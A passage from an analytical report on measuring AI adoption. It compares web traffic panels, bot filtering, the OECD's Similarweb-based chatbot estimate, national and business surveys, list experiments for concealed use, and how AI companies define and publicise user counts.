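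By October both firms were undergoing them. In the IAB's *New York Time Misses Real News*, Rothenberg wrote that the two sides still disagreed about how much cookie deletion mattered, but that server logs and panels were far more valuable together than apart. Logs can give an exact count of requests, and panels can show what sort of people made them. Comscore hoped one of its critics would release detailed server data to compare with its own. Matching a site's records with the panel's for the same computers would have shown how much of the gap came from deleted cookies and how much from people the panel had missed. Outsiders would need a chatbot company to share similar data before they could test a panel's estimate of the chatbot's users.

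### Automated traffic

Servers also receive requests from bots, programs that fetch pages without a person reading them. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides this traffic by how hard it is to detect. "General" invalid traffic includes requests from search engines' crawlers and known data centres. Measurement companies can remove it with lists and routine checks. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic includes software running on hijacked home computers and bots that imitate people. It takes deeper analysis to find. The Council requires accredited services to remove the general kind but only strongly encourages them to look for the sophisticated kind. Google says its own filters are unlikely to catch everything.

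When bots make a larger share of requests, the ones a filter misses inflate traffic estimates more. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content in early June 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). If a filter caught nine in ten of those requests, bots would still account for 12% of the remaining traffic. If bots made only 30% of requests, the same filter would reduce their share to 4%. A site's measured traffic could therefore grow because bot traffic grew, even with no new human visitors and no change in the filter.

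Crawlers collecting text to train AI models made 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). Traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms is growing faster. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, that this traffic rose nearly eightyfold in a year.

An agent that books a flight for someone generates web traffic that is automated but not fraudulent. HUMAN Security treats self-declared agents as general invalid traffic and filters them out. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists agents with a human involved among the "grey areas", and the council expects to finish new standards in early 2027. Removing agents makes sense when an advertiser is paying for human attention, but the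 resulting traffic counts leave out AI use that is relevant to risk monitoring. A household panel could have the opposite problem if its software recorded pages an agent had opened as pages a person had read.

### The OECD's measure of chatbot use

The OECD.AI estimate in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* comes from Similarweb, a company that sells traffic estimates for websites it does not own. Similarweb combines four sources: visitor statistics that millions of sites and apps share with it, browsing data from people who use its consumer products, data bought from or exchanged with partners such as internet providers, and public information. Machine-learning models turn these into an estimate for each site. Outsiders cannot check the models or tell from the public descriptions how much of the ChatGPT estimate comes from the consumer browsing data.

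The OECD team took monthly visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites in 37 countries, removed people who had visited more than one, and divided by population. Suppose that in a country of 1,000 people, 240 visit ChatGPT, 90 visit Gemini and 30 visit Claude. Adding these gives 360. If 60 people visit both ChatGPT and Gemini, 24 both ChatGPT and Claude, 12 both Gemini and Claude, and 10 of them all three, then:

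distinct visitors = 360 − (60 + 24 + 12) + 10 = 274

The 10 are added back because the sum counted them three times and the subtraction removed them three times. The usage rate is 27.4%, whereas simple addition would give 36%. None of the three companies can work out this overlap from its own server records, so Similarweb has to estimate the overlap from people whose browsing it can follow across sites. In a small country, few of those people will use Claude.

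The team says it ignored other chatbots because nearly everyone who uses one also visits ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Leaving them out may still give a good estimate of the number of users, but it hides which chatbots they use. People under 25 are much more likely than older people to use Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. A teenager who visits ChatGPT once and spends every evening on Character.AI counts as one chatbot user, the same as someone who only looked up a recipe.

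A person who visits from both a phone's browser and a laptop can also be counted twice. Similarweb's *Websites Dataset (Traffic and Engagement)* offers separate figures for desktop visitors, mobile visitors and individuals across both. The OECD team defines its visitors as distinct users and explains how it removed overlap between chatbots, but not how it treated overlap between devices.

On this measure, average use rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Singapore went from 36% to 63%, and the rates in Japan and Türkiye more than doubled. The share of visitors aged 35 and over grew from 38% in February 2024 to 48% in February 2026. The measure excludes phone apps and use through an API, which lets other software use a model, so it would understate growth if people moved to either. For example, if 20% of chatbot users used only the app in January 2025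 and 35% did in January 2026, total use would have risen from 22.5% to 43% of the population, an increase of 91% instead of the measured 56%.

The choice of population also affects these estimates. Eurostat's figure of just under 33% covers people aged 16 to 74, whereas the OECD's 27% for late 2025 is a share of everyone, including infants. If three quarters of people are aged 16 to 74 and nobody else uses chatbots, 27% of everyone is 36% of that age group. The OECD figure may therefore be higher than Eurostat's for the same age group, despite its narrower definition of use and shorter window.

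The correlations of 0.63 with Eurostat and 0.78 with Microsoft cannot show which level of usage is right, because multiplying one set of figures by any positive number leaves the correlation unchanged. If true usage in three countries is 20%, 40% and 60%, a method that reports 10%, 20% and 30% correlates perfectly with the truth but gives half the true figure in each country. Comparing countries at one time also does not test the rise from 18% to 28%. Microsoft's estimates are not a direct count either, because they rely on assumptions about its market share and about internet access.

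Jansen and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Similarweb with Google Analytics, which counts visitors with cookies on the site itself, for 86 websites over a year. The two ranked the sites similarly, but Similarweb's average for unique visitors was 38.7% lower. Part of that gap probably arises because Google Analytics can count one person several times when cookies disappear. Deleted cookies should affect visit counts much less, but Similarweb's were still 19.4% lower, so either it missed real traffic or Google Analytics included traffic that it should not have. Similarweb tells customers to expect its trends, but not its exact figures, to match their own data.

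### Browsing panels in American homes

Panels can also follow the same people before and after they start using a chatbot. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used Comscore's records of home computers from 2021 to 2024. They started with 303,244 machines and kept 199,783 after removing work computers, those without data on age and income, and those with under an hour of browsing in the year to June 2022. Comscore drops visits shorter than three seconds and traffic it identifies as automated.

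The sample was large but not representative. The head of household was aged 45 to 54 in 39% of its households, compared with 18% of internet-using households in the Census Bureau's survey. Only 14% had a head aged 65 or over, compared with 25% in the Census Bureau's survey. The researchers weighted the sample to match the census by age and income, but this doesn't correct any nonresponse bias within those groups.

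By the end of 2023, 9.3% of households had visited ChatGPT at least once on the tracked computer. A year later 16.3% had, including 24.1% of young households and 10.6% of old ones. Adoption thus grew by 75%, while ChatGPT's share of all browsing time nearly tripled, from 0.14% to 0.40%. Share of browsing time is the better guide to exposure, because the adoption figure still counts households that tried ChatGPT once and gave up, so it can never fall.

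Blank and colleagues regard their adoption rates as comparable to survey rates, but as a lower bound because they exclude use on phones and at work. The bound is loose. A Pew survey in February 2024 found that 23% of adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the household figure for that spring (11.9%), even though a household counts if any member uses it on the tracked computer.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how adopting ChatGPT changes the rest of a household's time online. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would mislead, because someone who has just lost a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites. So the researchers looked at households' browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more of their time on sites ChatGPT could partly replace, such as Wikipedia, were more likely to adopt it later. The researchers used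 this difference to isolate the effect of adoption. They estimated that ChatGPT left time on productive sites unchanged and multiplied time on leisure sites by roughly 4.5 (about 150 log points). They infer that it made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient.

That very large effect depends on how well the panel measures adoption. For each unit on the researchers' (logarithmic) scale of past browsing, households were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT and their leisure browsing grew by 2.9 log points more. Dividing the second by the first gives the effect per adopter:

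0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5, or about 150 log points

Comscore's software could not record adoption on phones. If past browsing raised phone adoption by another 1.9 percentage points, the divisor should be 0.038, and the effect would fall to about 76 log points, or a little more than a doubling. Undercounting AI users can thus make AI's effect on each user look larger than it is.

Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* used a much smaller panel with better recruitment. The polling company Ipsos recruits its general panel from a random sample of postal addresses, and some members also let it track their phones, tablets or computers. Pew bought one month of browsing records, for March 2025, covering 900 adults and about 2.5 million page visits. Pew Research Center reports how it arrived at the 900:

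| Stage | Panellists remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a pilot survey in November 2023 | 1,254 | |
| Still in Ipsos's general panel in March 2025 | 1,206 | 48 |
| Still in its tracking panel | 1,102 | 104 |
| Consented to Ipsos sharing their individual browsing data | 992 | 110 |
| Active on the tracking panel in March 2025 | 900 | 92 |

The panel lost 354 of 1,254 people (28%), but only 110 of them did not agree to share their data. All 1,254 were already in the tracking panel, so the table leaves out everyone who had turned Ipsos down earlier, either when it first wrote to them or when it asked to track their devices.

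During the month, 13% of the panel visited the website of a chatbot or other generative AI tool, as did 20% of those aged 18 to 29. An earlier Pew survey, from August 2024, found that a third of adults had used a chatbot at some point. That figure is higher partly because it covers a longer period and partly because the browsing data excluded apps and could miss work computers. In the same month, 58% of the panel made a search that produced an AI-written summary. The panel's rate of AI use is 13% if reading these summaries doesn't count as use, and at least 58% if it does.

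The missing panellists could affect the 13% figure more than sampling error, which is about two percentage points either way. If we ignore the weights, 13% of the 900 remaining panellists is 117 people. If none of the 354 lost panellists visited an AI tool, the rate for the original group would be 9%, and if all of them did, it would be 38%. Neither extreme is likely, but the browsing data can't be used to narrow the range.

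### Who refuses tracking

People who refuse tracking leave no browsing record, so the evidence about them is indirect. In 2007 Rothenberg named ethnic and racial minorities and young men as groups that audience research persistently undersampled. Comscore attracts households with incentives such as free software, which probably appeal less to people who worry about privacy. Pew's participants had to install a VPN, software that routes a device's internet traffic through another company's servers. Comscore's cookie study also included only people who had accepted tracking. Those who refuse it may well delete cookies more often, so a server's overcount could be larger than the study suggests.

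For risk monitoring, the bigger concern is that people who have sensitive conversations are probably more likely to refuse to join a panel. Suppose one chatbot user in 1,000 discusses self-harm in a given month, and a panel firm can recruit 3% of users in general but only 1% of those who discuss self-harm. The rate in the panel will be about one in 3,000. Weighting by age, sex and income cannot correct this, just as it could not correct for the young men missing from Nielsen's New York ratings. The trend would still be right if the ratio between the two recruitment rates stayed the same, but a widely reported suicide or data leak could change it. Panel members can also hide sensitive conversations by using a device without the firm's software.

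Both sources also don't identify use by children. Pew's panel includes only adults. Comscore's data record the age of the head of the household, so a 15-year-old's visit to ChatGPT on the family computer appears under a parent's age. Visits the child makes on a phone are not recorded.

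## Surveys that ask people and firms about AI use

A survey can reach people who do not use AI and so do not appear in any provider's records. It can also cover every provider at once. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home, Copilot at the office and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on a laptop can report all three, whereas each company has records of only its own product and no company has records of the model on the laptop.

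The strongest design is the probability survey, in which researchers pick people at random from the whole population so that everyone has a known chance of selection. People can still refuse to take part, and those who respond may answer wrongly because they forget what they did, misjudge whether it was AI or are unwilling to admit it.

### Three figures for Romania

Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, list three estimates of how many Romanians use AI:

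| Survey | What counts as use | How recent or frequent | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | Generative AI tools | In the past three months | Representative sample aged 16 to 74 | 17.8% |
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne, November 2024 to January 2025 | AI in general | At least every few months | Online panel of about 1,000 | 62% |
| AtlasIntel, 2026 | AI in at least one context | Any frequency | Commercial survey | 83% |

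The gap between Eurostat's 18% and KPMG's 62% probably comes mostly from differences in how the surveys define AI use and whom they sample. For example, someone who talks to a voice assistant but has never used a chatbot can truthfully answer yes to KPMG and no to Eurostat. Growth in AI use cannot explain the gap, because KPMG asked first. The time periods in the questions probably explain little of it, since "at least every few months" and "in the past three months" describe much the same people.

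KPMG surveyed people who had signed up to take online surveys. It acknowledges that such panels over-represent young, urban and university-educated people in emerging economies, and 56% of its Romanian respondents had a degree. If 75% of graduates and 45% of everyone else used AI, a sample with 56% graduates would give 62%, while a population with 20% graduates would give 51%. At these hypothetical rates, education accounts for 11 points of the 44-point gap. Age cannot account for the rest, because even among Romanians aged 16 to 24, Eurostat found only 44.1% using generative AI. The broader definition probably matters a good deal. Panel members' enthusiasm for technology may too, and weighting by age or education would not correct for it.

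The period matters for AtlasIntel's 83%, because a person who tried an AI tool once, two years ago, could count as a user. AtlasIntel also ran its survey about a year after KPMG did, so some of the difference between their results may be real growth in AI use.

The ranking of countries also depends on the survey. Eurostat found that 48.4% of Danes used generative AI, the highest rate in the EU, and 17.8% of Romanians, the lowest. KPMG found that 57% of Danes and 62% of Romanians used AI. Lucau and colleagues use Eurostat as their benchmark for usage because only its sample represents the whole population. That is the right choice for generative AI, but Eurostat did not ask about AI in general, so its figure for Romania does not disprove KPMG's.

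The effect of the reference period is clearer in Denmark. The Reuters Institute found in mid-2025 that 34% of Danes had used at least one of a list of generative AI tools in the past week, while Eurostat's figure for the past three months was 48.4%. The Reuters Institute used an online volunteer panel, which probably raised its figure, so the shorter period may have lowered it by more than the 14-point difference.

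### American workers and American firms

Gallup surveys a large panel of American workers and defines AI broadly, as algorithms that do what humans typically do, according to Brookings' *Counting AI*. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in Gallup's results for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. Another Gallup study, described in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026), put weekly use at 28%. The share of employees counted as AI users therefore depends heavily on how often they must use it to be counted.

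The Real-Time Population Survey asks adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI only. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that 45.2% of those with jobs used it for work in May 2026, but that it took up 6.3% of all work hours. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spend about 14% of their work time using it, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week.

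Firms report much lower figures. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey found that 25.0% of American businesses with employees had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied. One reason is that most firms are tiny. The next table combines the distribution of firms and jobs from Allen's (2026) Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, with the Census adoption rates that Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The adoption rates are averaged over six surveys to early October.

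| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Counting every firm equally gives an average of 23%, because the first row outweighs the rest. This figure describes the typical business. Weighting firms by number of employees gives 34%, which describes the typical worker's employer.

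The share of workers who use AI differs from both the share of firms that use it and the share of workers employed by those firms. Suppose one firm has 910 employees and nine others have 10 each. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40% of its staff do so, then 10% of firms use AI, 91% of workers are employed by a firm that does, and 36% of workers use it themselves. The real figures for late 2025 had the same order. Allen reports that 18% of firms used AI in the Census survey, 78% of workers were employed by AI-using firms in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, and 41% of workers used AI in the Real-Time Population Survey.

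Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to this weighting and to the Atlanta survey's larger firms. Later Census data suggest that weighting explains only a modest part. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper on a special supplement to the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that weighting by employment raised this to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points. John Haltiwanger, an economist who worked on the supplement, argues in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the Census data give similar results to the Federal Reserve surveys when limited to similar firms and industries. But the working paper found employment-weighted use of only 60% to 70% even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, so a different mix of firms does not fully explain the 78%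 either.

The rest of the gap probably comes from who answers and what they count as AI use. Allen notes that executives may know more about AI use across their company than whoever fills in the Census form, but may also feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of Census respondents said they did not know whether their business used AI. If all of those businesses did, the Census figure would rise from 18% to about 29%, still far below 78%. An executive may also say yes on the basis of very little use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, 69% of whose firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

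In McKinsey's company survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit. A company must use AI to see such an effect, yet the Census Bureau finds that only about a quarter of firms use AI at all. McKinsey's respondents must therefore be a very different set of companies from the Bureau's, or define AI much more broadly.

Payment records don't rely on firms to describe their own AI use, but they have selection biases of their own. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. The data appear to come from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills. Costa's *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) says Ramp's index covers more than 70,000 American businesses. Firms that choose such a service may well be quicker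 than others to buy AI. Costa also points out that the two most-cited surveys of corporate AI buying come from venture capital firms with stakes in the results, Menlo Ventures (an investor in Anthropic) and Andreessen Horowitz (an investor in OpenAI).

### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reports that the share answering yes to this question rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17%. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements, for example, should have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

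Very little of that seven-point jump can be real growth. A government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so only about six weeks separate the two wordings. Adoption had grown by 3.9 percentage points in the previous year, which is less than half a point every six weeks.

The change in wording also altered comparisons between industries. Allen reports that the rate of AI use rose by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. Those increases put the old rates at about 23% and just under 5%, so the rate in professional services had been nearly five times that in manufacturing. Under the new wording, it was less than three times as high. No single factor can therefore convert the old series into the new one, and anyone who used the old figures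 to compare industries' exposure to AI would have exaggerated the relative difference.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains how the old wording, which asked American firms only about AI use in production, had misled researchers. Surveys of workers put the United States ahead of Europe, while surveys of firms put Europe ahead, and some economists concluded that AI was spreading slowly among American businesses. But Eurostat asks firms about AI use for any business purpose, and only 21% of AI-using firms in the EU use it for production. Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it for production. The St. Louis Fed's economists applied this pattern to the American production figure for early 2025, about 7%, and predicted that 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose.

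The economists could test their method against the new question. American production use had meanwhile risen to 10%, for which the method predicts 45%, but the measured rate was 17%. The wording did affect the measured rate, but by less than the European pattern suggested. The economists suspect that the rest of the gap arises because Eurostat shows firms a list of eight technologies, such as speech recognition and machine learning, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. A list reminds people of technologies they would not have thought of. Two supplements to the Census survey that asked about more technologies or more business functions also found higher rates.

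The Bureau changed the question again from 19 October 2026, after an executive order on the government's terminology. Willison found that the Bureau now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The examples used to be technical terms such as "natural language processing" and now include marketing, coding, customer service and pricing.

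| Two weeks ending | Wording | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2026 | AI, any business function | 23.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | AI, any business function | 24.6% |
| 18 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence", new examples | 24.2% |
| 1 November 2026 | "Super Intelligence", new examples | 25.0% |

A dip of 0.4 points could be due to chance. The survey received about 20,000 answers a fortnight in late 2025, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points on each figure. The national rate therefore shows no clear effect from the new wording, but this doesn't prove the wording is harmless, because an odd term could have lowered the rate while more familiar examples raised it by as much.

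Those 20,000 answers came from the roughly 200,000 firms that the Bureau contacts each time, so about nine in ten did not reply. If firms that use AI are more willing to fill in an online form, or are too busy to do it, the survey has nonresponse bias even though its sample is large and random. The changes in wording would not reveal this bias.

### Worker reports against firm reports in Europe

One way to check a survey is to ask both workers and firms. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which interviewed about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries. Interviewers asked whether people used AI at work "that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and named ChatGPT and four other tools as examples. Overall, 12% said yes.

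Henseke then selected employees in the kinds of organisation that Eurostat's business survey covers: private firms in the EU with at least ten staff, outside farming, mining and finance. Of these workers, 13.8% used AI (95% confidence interval 12.4% to 15.2%), and 13.5% of the firms did. Across 303 combinations of country and industry, the correlation between worker and firm reports was 0.86.

The correlation is good evidence that both surveys find AI in the same places. The near-identical levels are weaker evidence than they look, because the share of workers who use AI and the share of firms that use it are different quantities and need not match. They were 41% and 18% in the United States, and would be 36% and 10% in the ten-firm example above, even with every answer correct. Eurostat's business survey also counts technologies that employees may never see, such as machine learning in a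 warehouse system, while workers can report a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about. These differences could cancel out, leaving the two surveys with similar levels.

In the American supplement, 23% of firms reported that workers used AI for some task, and 18% reported using it in a business function, so some staff use AI that their firm has not formally adopted. But a representative of the firm answered both questions and could report only the use they knew about.

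### Use that people hide

Employees and students can have good reasons not to disclose that they use AI. Lucau and colleagues cite 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less for it. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) examines stigma, unclear rules and fear of a bad evaluation as reasons for not disclosing, though willingness to disclose does not measure how much use goes unreported.

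Researchers can estimate that amount with a list experiment. They give one random group a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. A second group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Nobody reveals which statements apply, so there is less reason to lie, and the estimate is:

share who did it = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it

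If the averages are 2.3 and 2.1, an estimated 20% of respondents engaged in the behaviour. If only 12% admit it when asked directly, about two in five of those who did it are hiding it.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In July 2026 the researchers recruited 2,500 adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. They asked 504 directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The other 1,996 each answered two lists, which gave two estimates to average. The researchers note that their question does not separate use that broke a study's rules from use the study allowed.

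Lists protect privacy but give less precise estimates, because the harmless items add noise. If the number of items people report has a standard deviation of 1, the double list with 1,996 people has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Asking 504 people directly gives a margin of under 3 points if 10% of them admit the behaviour. The difference between the two estimates has a margin of nearly 7 points, so a study of this size can detect widespread concealment but would probably miss it if 10% admitted the behaviour and 13% had done it.

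Another indirect method is to ask people how many of their peers use AI. If 40% of a class admit using it for essays but on average think that 70% of their classmates do, some of them may be concealing their own use. They may also be overestimating their classmates' use, perhaps because one student talks about ChatGPT constantly or because they have seen news stories about cheating. The gap between the two answers therefore suggests concealment but can't be used to measure how much there is.

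The most direct check on survey answers would compare them with a record of what each person did. Any use that people forgot or hid would appear in the record but not in their answers. But people who agree to be tracked probably have less to hide. Company spending records allow a partial check. Costa describes a firm that found $120,000 of yearly AI spending on employees' cards that appeared on no provider's dashboard. A manager reporting from those dashboards would have unknowingly left it out.

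Embarrassment may raise reported AI use as well as lower it. Allen suggests that firms once had reason to understate their use because they worried about security, and that leaders may now be tempted to overstate it. If that is right, part of the growth measured since 2023 reflects a change in what people choose to report rather than in how much they use AI.

### Use that people do not recognise

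Many people use AI inside other products without thinking of it as AI. Someone who reads the summary above a page of search results or accepts a suggested reply to an email may sincerely answer no when asked whether they use AI tools. Henseke acknowledges that the European workers' survey captures only AI that workers notice. A telephone survey of EU workers in 2024 and 2025, which Henseke cites, asked whether they had used any "AI-powered tools" in the past 12 months, and 30% said yes, compared with 12% in the face-to-face survey. The longer period and later date explain some of the difference, but the broader wording probably explains a good part of it.

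Naming products in the question makes answers more consistent because respondents have the same examples in mind, but it also ties the question to the products available when it was written. The European survey's list included Jasper and Midjourney alongside ChatGPT, and a respondent whose word processor has since gained the same abilities might not think to count it. As AI becomes a normal part of office software, a survey can show flat or even falling use while actual use rises.

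For risk monitoring, whether people recognize that they are using AI matters more for some harms than for others. People who confide in a chatbot know they are talking to one, but someone who gets wrong medical information from a search summary may not realize that a model wrote it. If they don't, they won't report it when a survey asks about harm from AI.

### Rare and shameful uses

Surveys, like panels, find very few people who use AI in rare ways, and even fewer when people are ashamed to admit it. If one adult in 1,000 discussed self-harm with a chatbot in the past month and half of such adults deny it, a survey of 10,000 adults will find about five.

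A list experiment, the usual method for asking about behavior people are ashamed to admit, is useless for measuring an effect this small. Under the same assumptions as before, it would take nearly 8 million respondents to reduce the margin of error to 0.1 percentage points, which is the size of the effect itself.

Wrong answers in the other direction can do even more damage. Some respondents click without reading, and some let an AI tool answer for them. Sehgal and colleagues found AI-assisted submissions to be rare and highly concentrated, though researchers routinely approved them. For a question about whether people use chatbots at all, a few such answers hardly matter. For a rare behaviour they can swamp the truth:

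reported share = true share × share who admit it + (1 − true share) × share of the rest who wrongly say yes

If 0.1% of respondents have used AI in a particular way, half of them admit it, and 0.5% of everyone else ticks yes by mistake, the survey result will be 0.55%, more than five times the true rate. About nine in ten of those who answered yes never did it, so a follow-up question about what happened next would mostly collect answers from people to whom nothing happened.

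Surveys do better with sensitive uses that are common. If 20% of adults ask chatbots for advice about their feelings, a random sample of 10,000 measures the share who admit it to within about 0.8 percentage points. A trend in that share is meaningful as long as people's willingness to admit it stays the same. For rarer uses, researchers can survey groups in which they are more common. Among 1,000 patients at clinics that treat suicidal thoughts, perhaps 100 will have discussed those thoughts with a chatbot, enough to compare them with the other 900. This would leave out people who never sought treatment. General surveys also miss the youngest users, because Eurostat's begins at age 16 and the Real-Time Population Survey at 18.

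## What AI companies count and what their counts leave out

AI companies can measure usage without surveys because their servers record every log-in and message, including the rare uses that a survey of 10,000 adults would miss. To count users from these records, a company has to define what a user is, and outsiders usually see only the resulting count.

### From a log-in to a headline

The company first decides what makes an account active. Opening the app may be enough, or the user may have to send a message. Some visitors never log in, which ChatGPT has allowed since 2024. The company can recognise them only by a cookie or a device identifier, so people who clear their cookies are counted several times, as happened on the websites Comscore studied in 2006.

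Companies also have to match accounts to people. Two accounts with the same phone number or payment card probably belong to one person, but someone's work and private accounts may share neither. Companies must also decide how to treat accounts operated by software and AI features inside other products, such as search engines.

The next table shows how much these choices could matter for an invented company.

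| Choice | Effect on the weekly count |
|---|---|
| Start with personal accounts that sent a message | 100 million |
| Add accounts that opened the app but sent nothing | +12 million |
| Add logged-out use, counted by browser | +25 million |
| Add accounts that employers and schools pay for | +8 million |
| Add people who saw an AI answer in the company's search engine | +60 million |
| Remove accounts that software operates | −3 million |
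| Merge accounts that seem to belong to one person | −9 million |

The company could defend reporting 205 million weekly active users, counted with all the additions and neither removal, or 88 million, counted with both removals and no additions.

Company figures lose further detail before they reach the public. In October 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in a presentation that its Gemini app had more than 1 billion monthly active users. Its press release said only "one billion users", according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) repeated the figure without saying it was monthly.

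OpenAI's wording has changed too. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million "weekly ChatGPT users". A year later, its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could mean users of ChatGPT alone or of several products together. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, attributed the number to ChatGPT. It also reported over 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agents for office work and programming. Even if none of those people used ordinary ChatGPT, they would make up only about 3% of the 1.2 billion. The ambiguity would matter much more if the total included people who use other companies' products built on OpenAI's models.

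### Can 1.2 billion a week be compared with 1 billion a month?

Anyone active in a given week is also active in that month, so OpenAI, with 1.2 billion weekly users, has at least 1.2 billion monthly users. If OpenAI and Google counted the same things, OpenAI would be ahead, but by an unknown amount. Of Gemini's billion monthly users, the number active in a given week could be anywhere from about 230 million, if each person used it in only one week of the month, to the full billion. OpenAI would then have between 1.2 and about five times as many weekly users as Gemini.

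Old figures suggest that people returned to ChatGPT much more often than to Gemini. Documents in the US antitrust case against Google showed that Gemini had 35 million daily users and 350 million monthly users in March 2025. Google estimated that ChatGPT had 160 million daily users and about 600 million monthly users. So on an average day, a tenth of Gemini's monthly users were active, compared with more than a quarter of ChatGPT's. Both services have changed a great deal since then, and Alphabet's latest results include no daily figure for Gemini.

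The bigger obstacle to ranking the companies is that they may not be counting the same things. OpenAI's total may combine several products, while Google's covers only the Gemini app, not the AI summaries in its search engine. Google said in July 2025 that those summaries reached more than 2 billion people a month. If reading one counts as using AI, Google was ahead of OpenAI well before Gemini reached a billion users. A ranking by users is also fair only if both companies treat duplicate accounts, logged-out visitors and automated use the same way, and readers can't tell from the headline figures whether they do.

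Rijo cites an outside estimate, from Comscore, that ChatGPT's share of prompts to seven AI assistants in the United States fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. ChatGPT could still have gained users worldwide during those months, because Comscore measured only its share of US prompts, and the total number of those prompts was growing. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error.

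Even a single company's user counts can be hard to interpret. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and announced that summer that its models "now reach more than one billion active users". The Information had reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to a billion weekly users. If the billion was a weekly figure from the end of July, growth averaged about 2% a month from February to July, then more than 9% a month up to the 1.2 billion announced on 29 September. New products and students returning after the holidays may explain the acceleration, but a broader definition of a user could produce the same numbers. Some of the later growth may also have happened before August, since each figure is a round number that the company had "more than" reached.

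User counts also do not show which model people used. On 9 October 2026, Google withdrew two of the three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only Flash-Lite. Someone who kept using a free account is counted the same as before, even if the remaining model is more likely to give bad medical advice.

### Who gains from which number

AI companies publish user figures mostly where a large number helps them. In early 2026, OpenAI announced its 900 million weekly users alongside news that a ChatGPT advertising trial had reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks. Missing a target adds to the pressure to report growth. The Information reported that ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned.

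Near a legal threshold, the smaller number is more useful to the company. If a law set a threshold of 100 million users without defining "user", the hypothetical company above could report 205 million users to investors and 88 million to the regulator.

Companies can also choose which measure to publish. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showed figures on stage of 2 million weekly developers for 2023 and 4 million developers who "have built with OpenAI" for 2025. These figures don't show that usage doubled, because the later one is cumulative and can never fall. If only half of those 4 million still used OpenAI's tools each week, the number of weekly developers would not have grown since 2023.

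Alphabet's results have a gap of another kind, as Rijo's comparison of five quarters shows:

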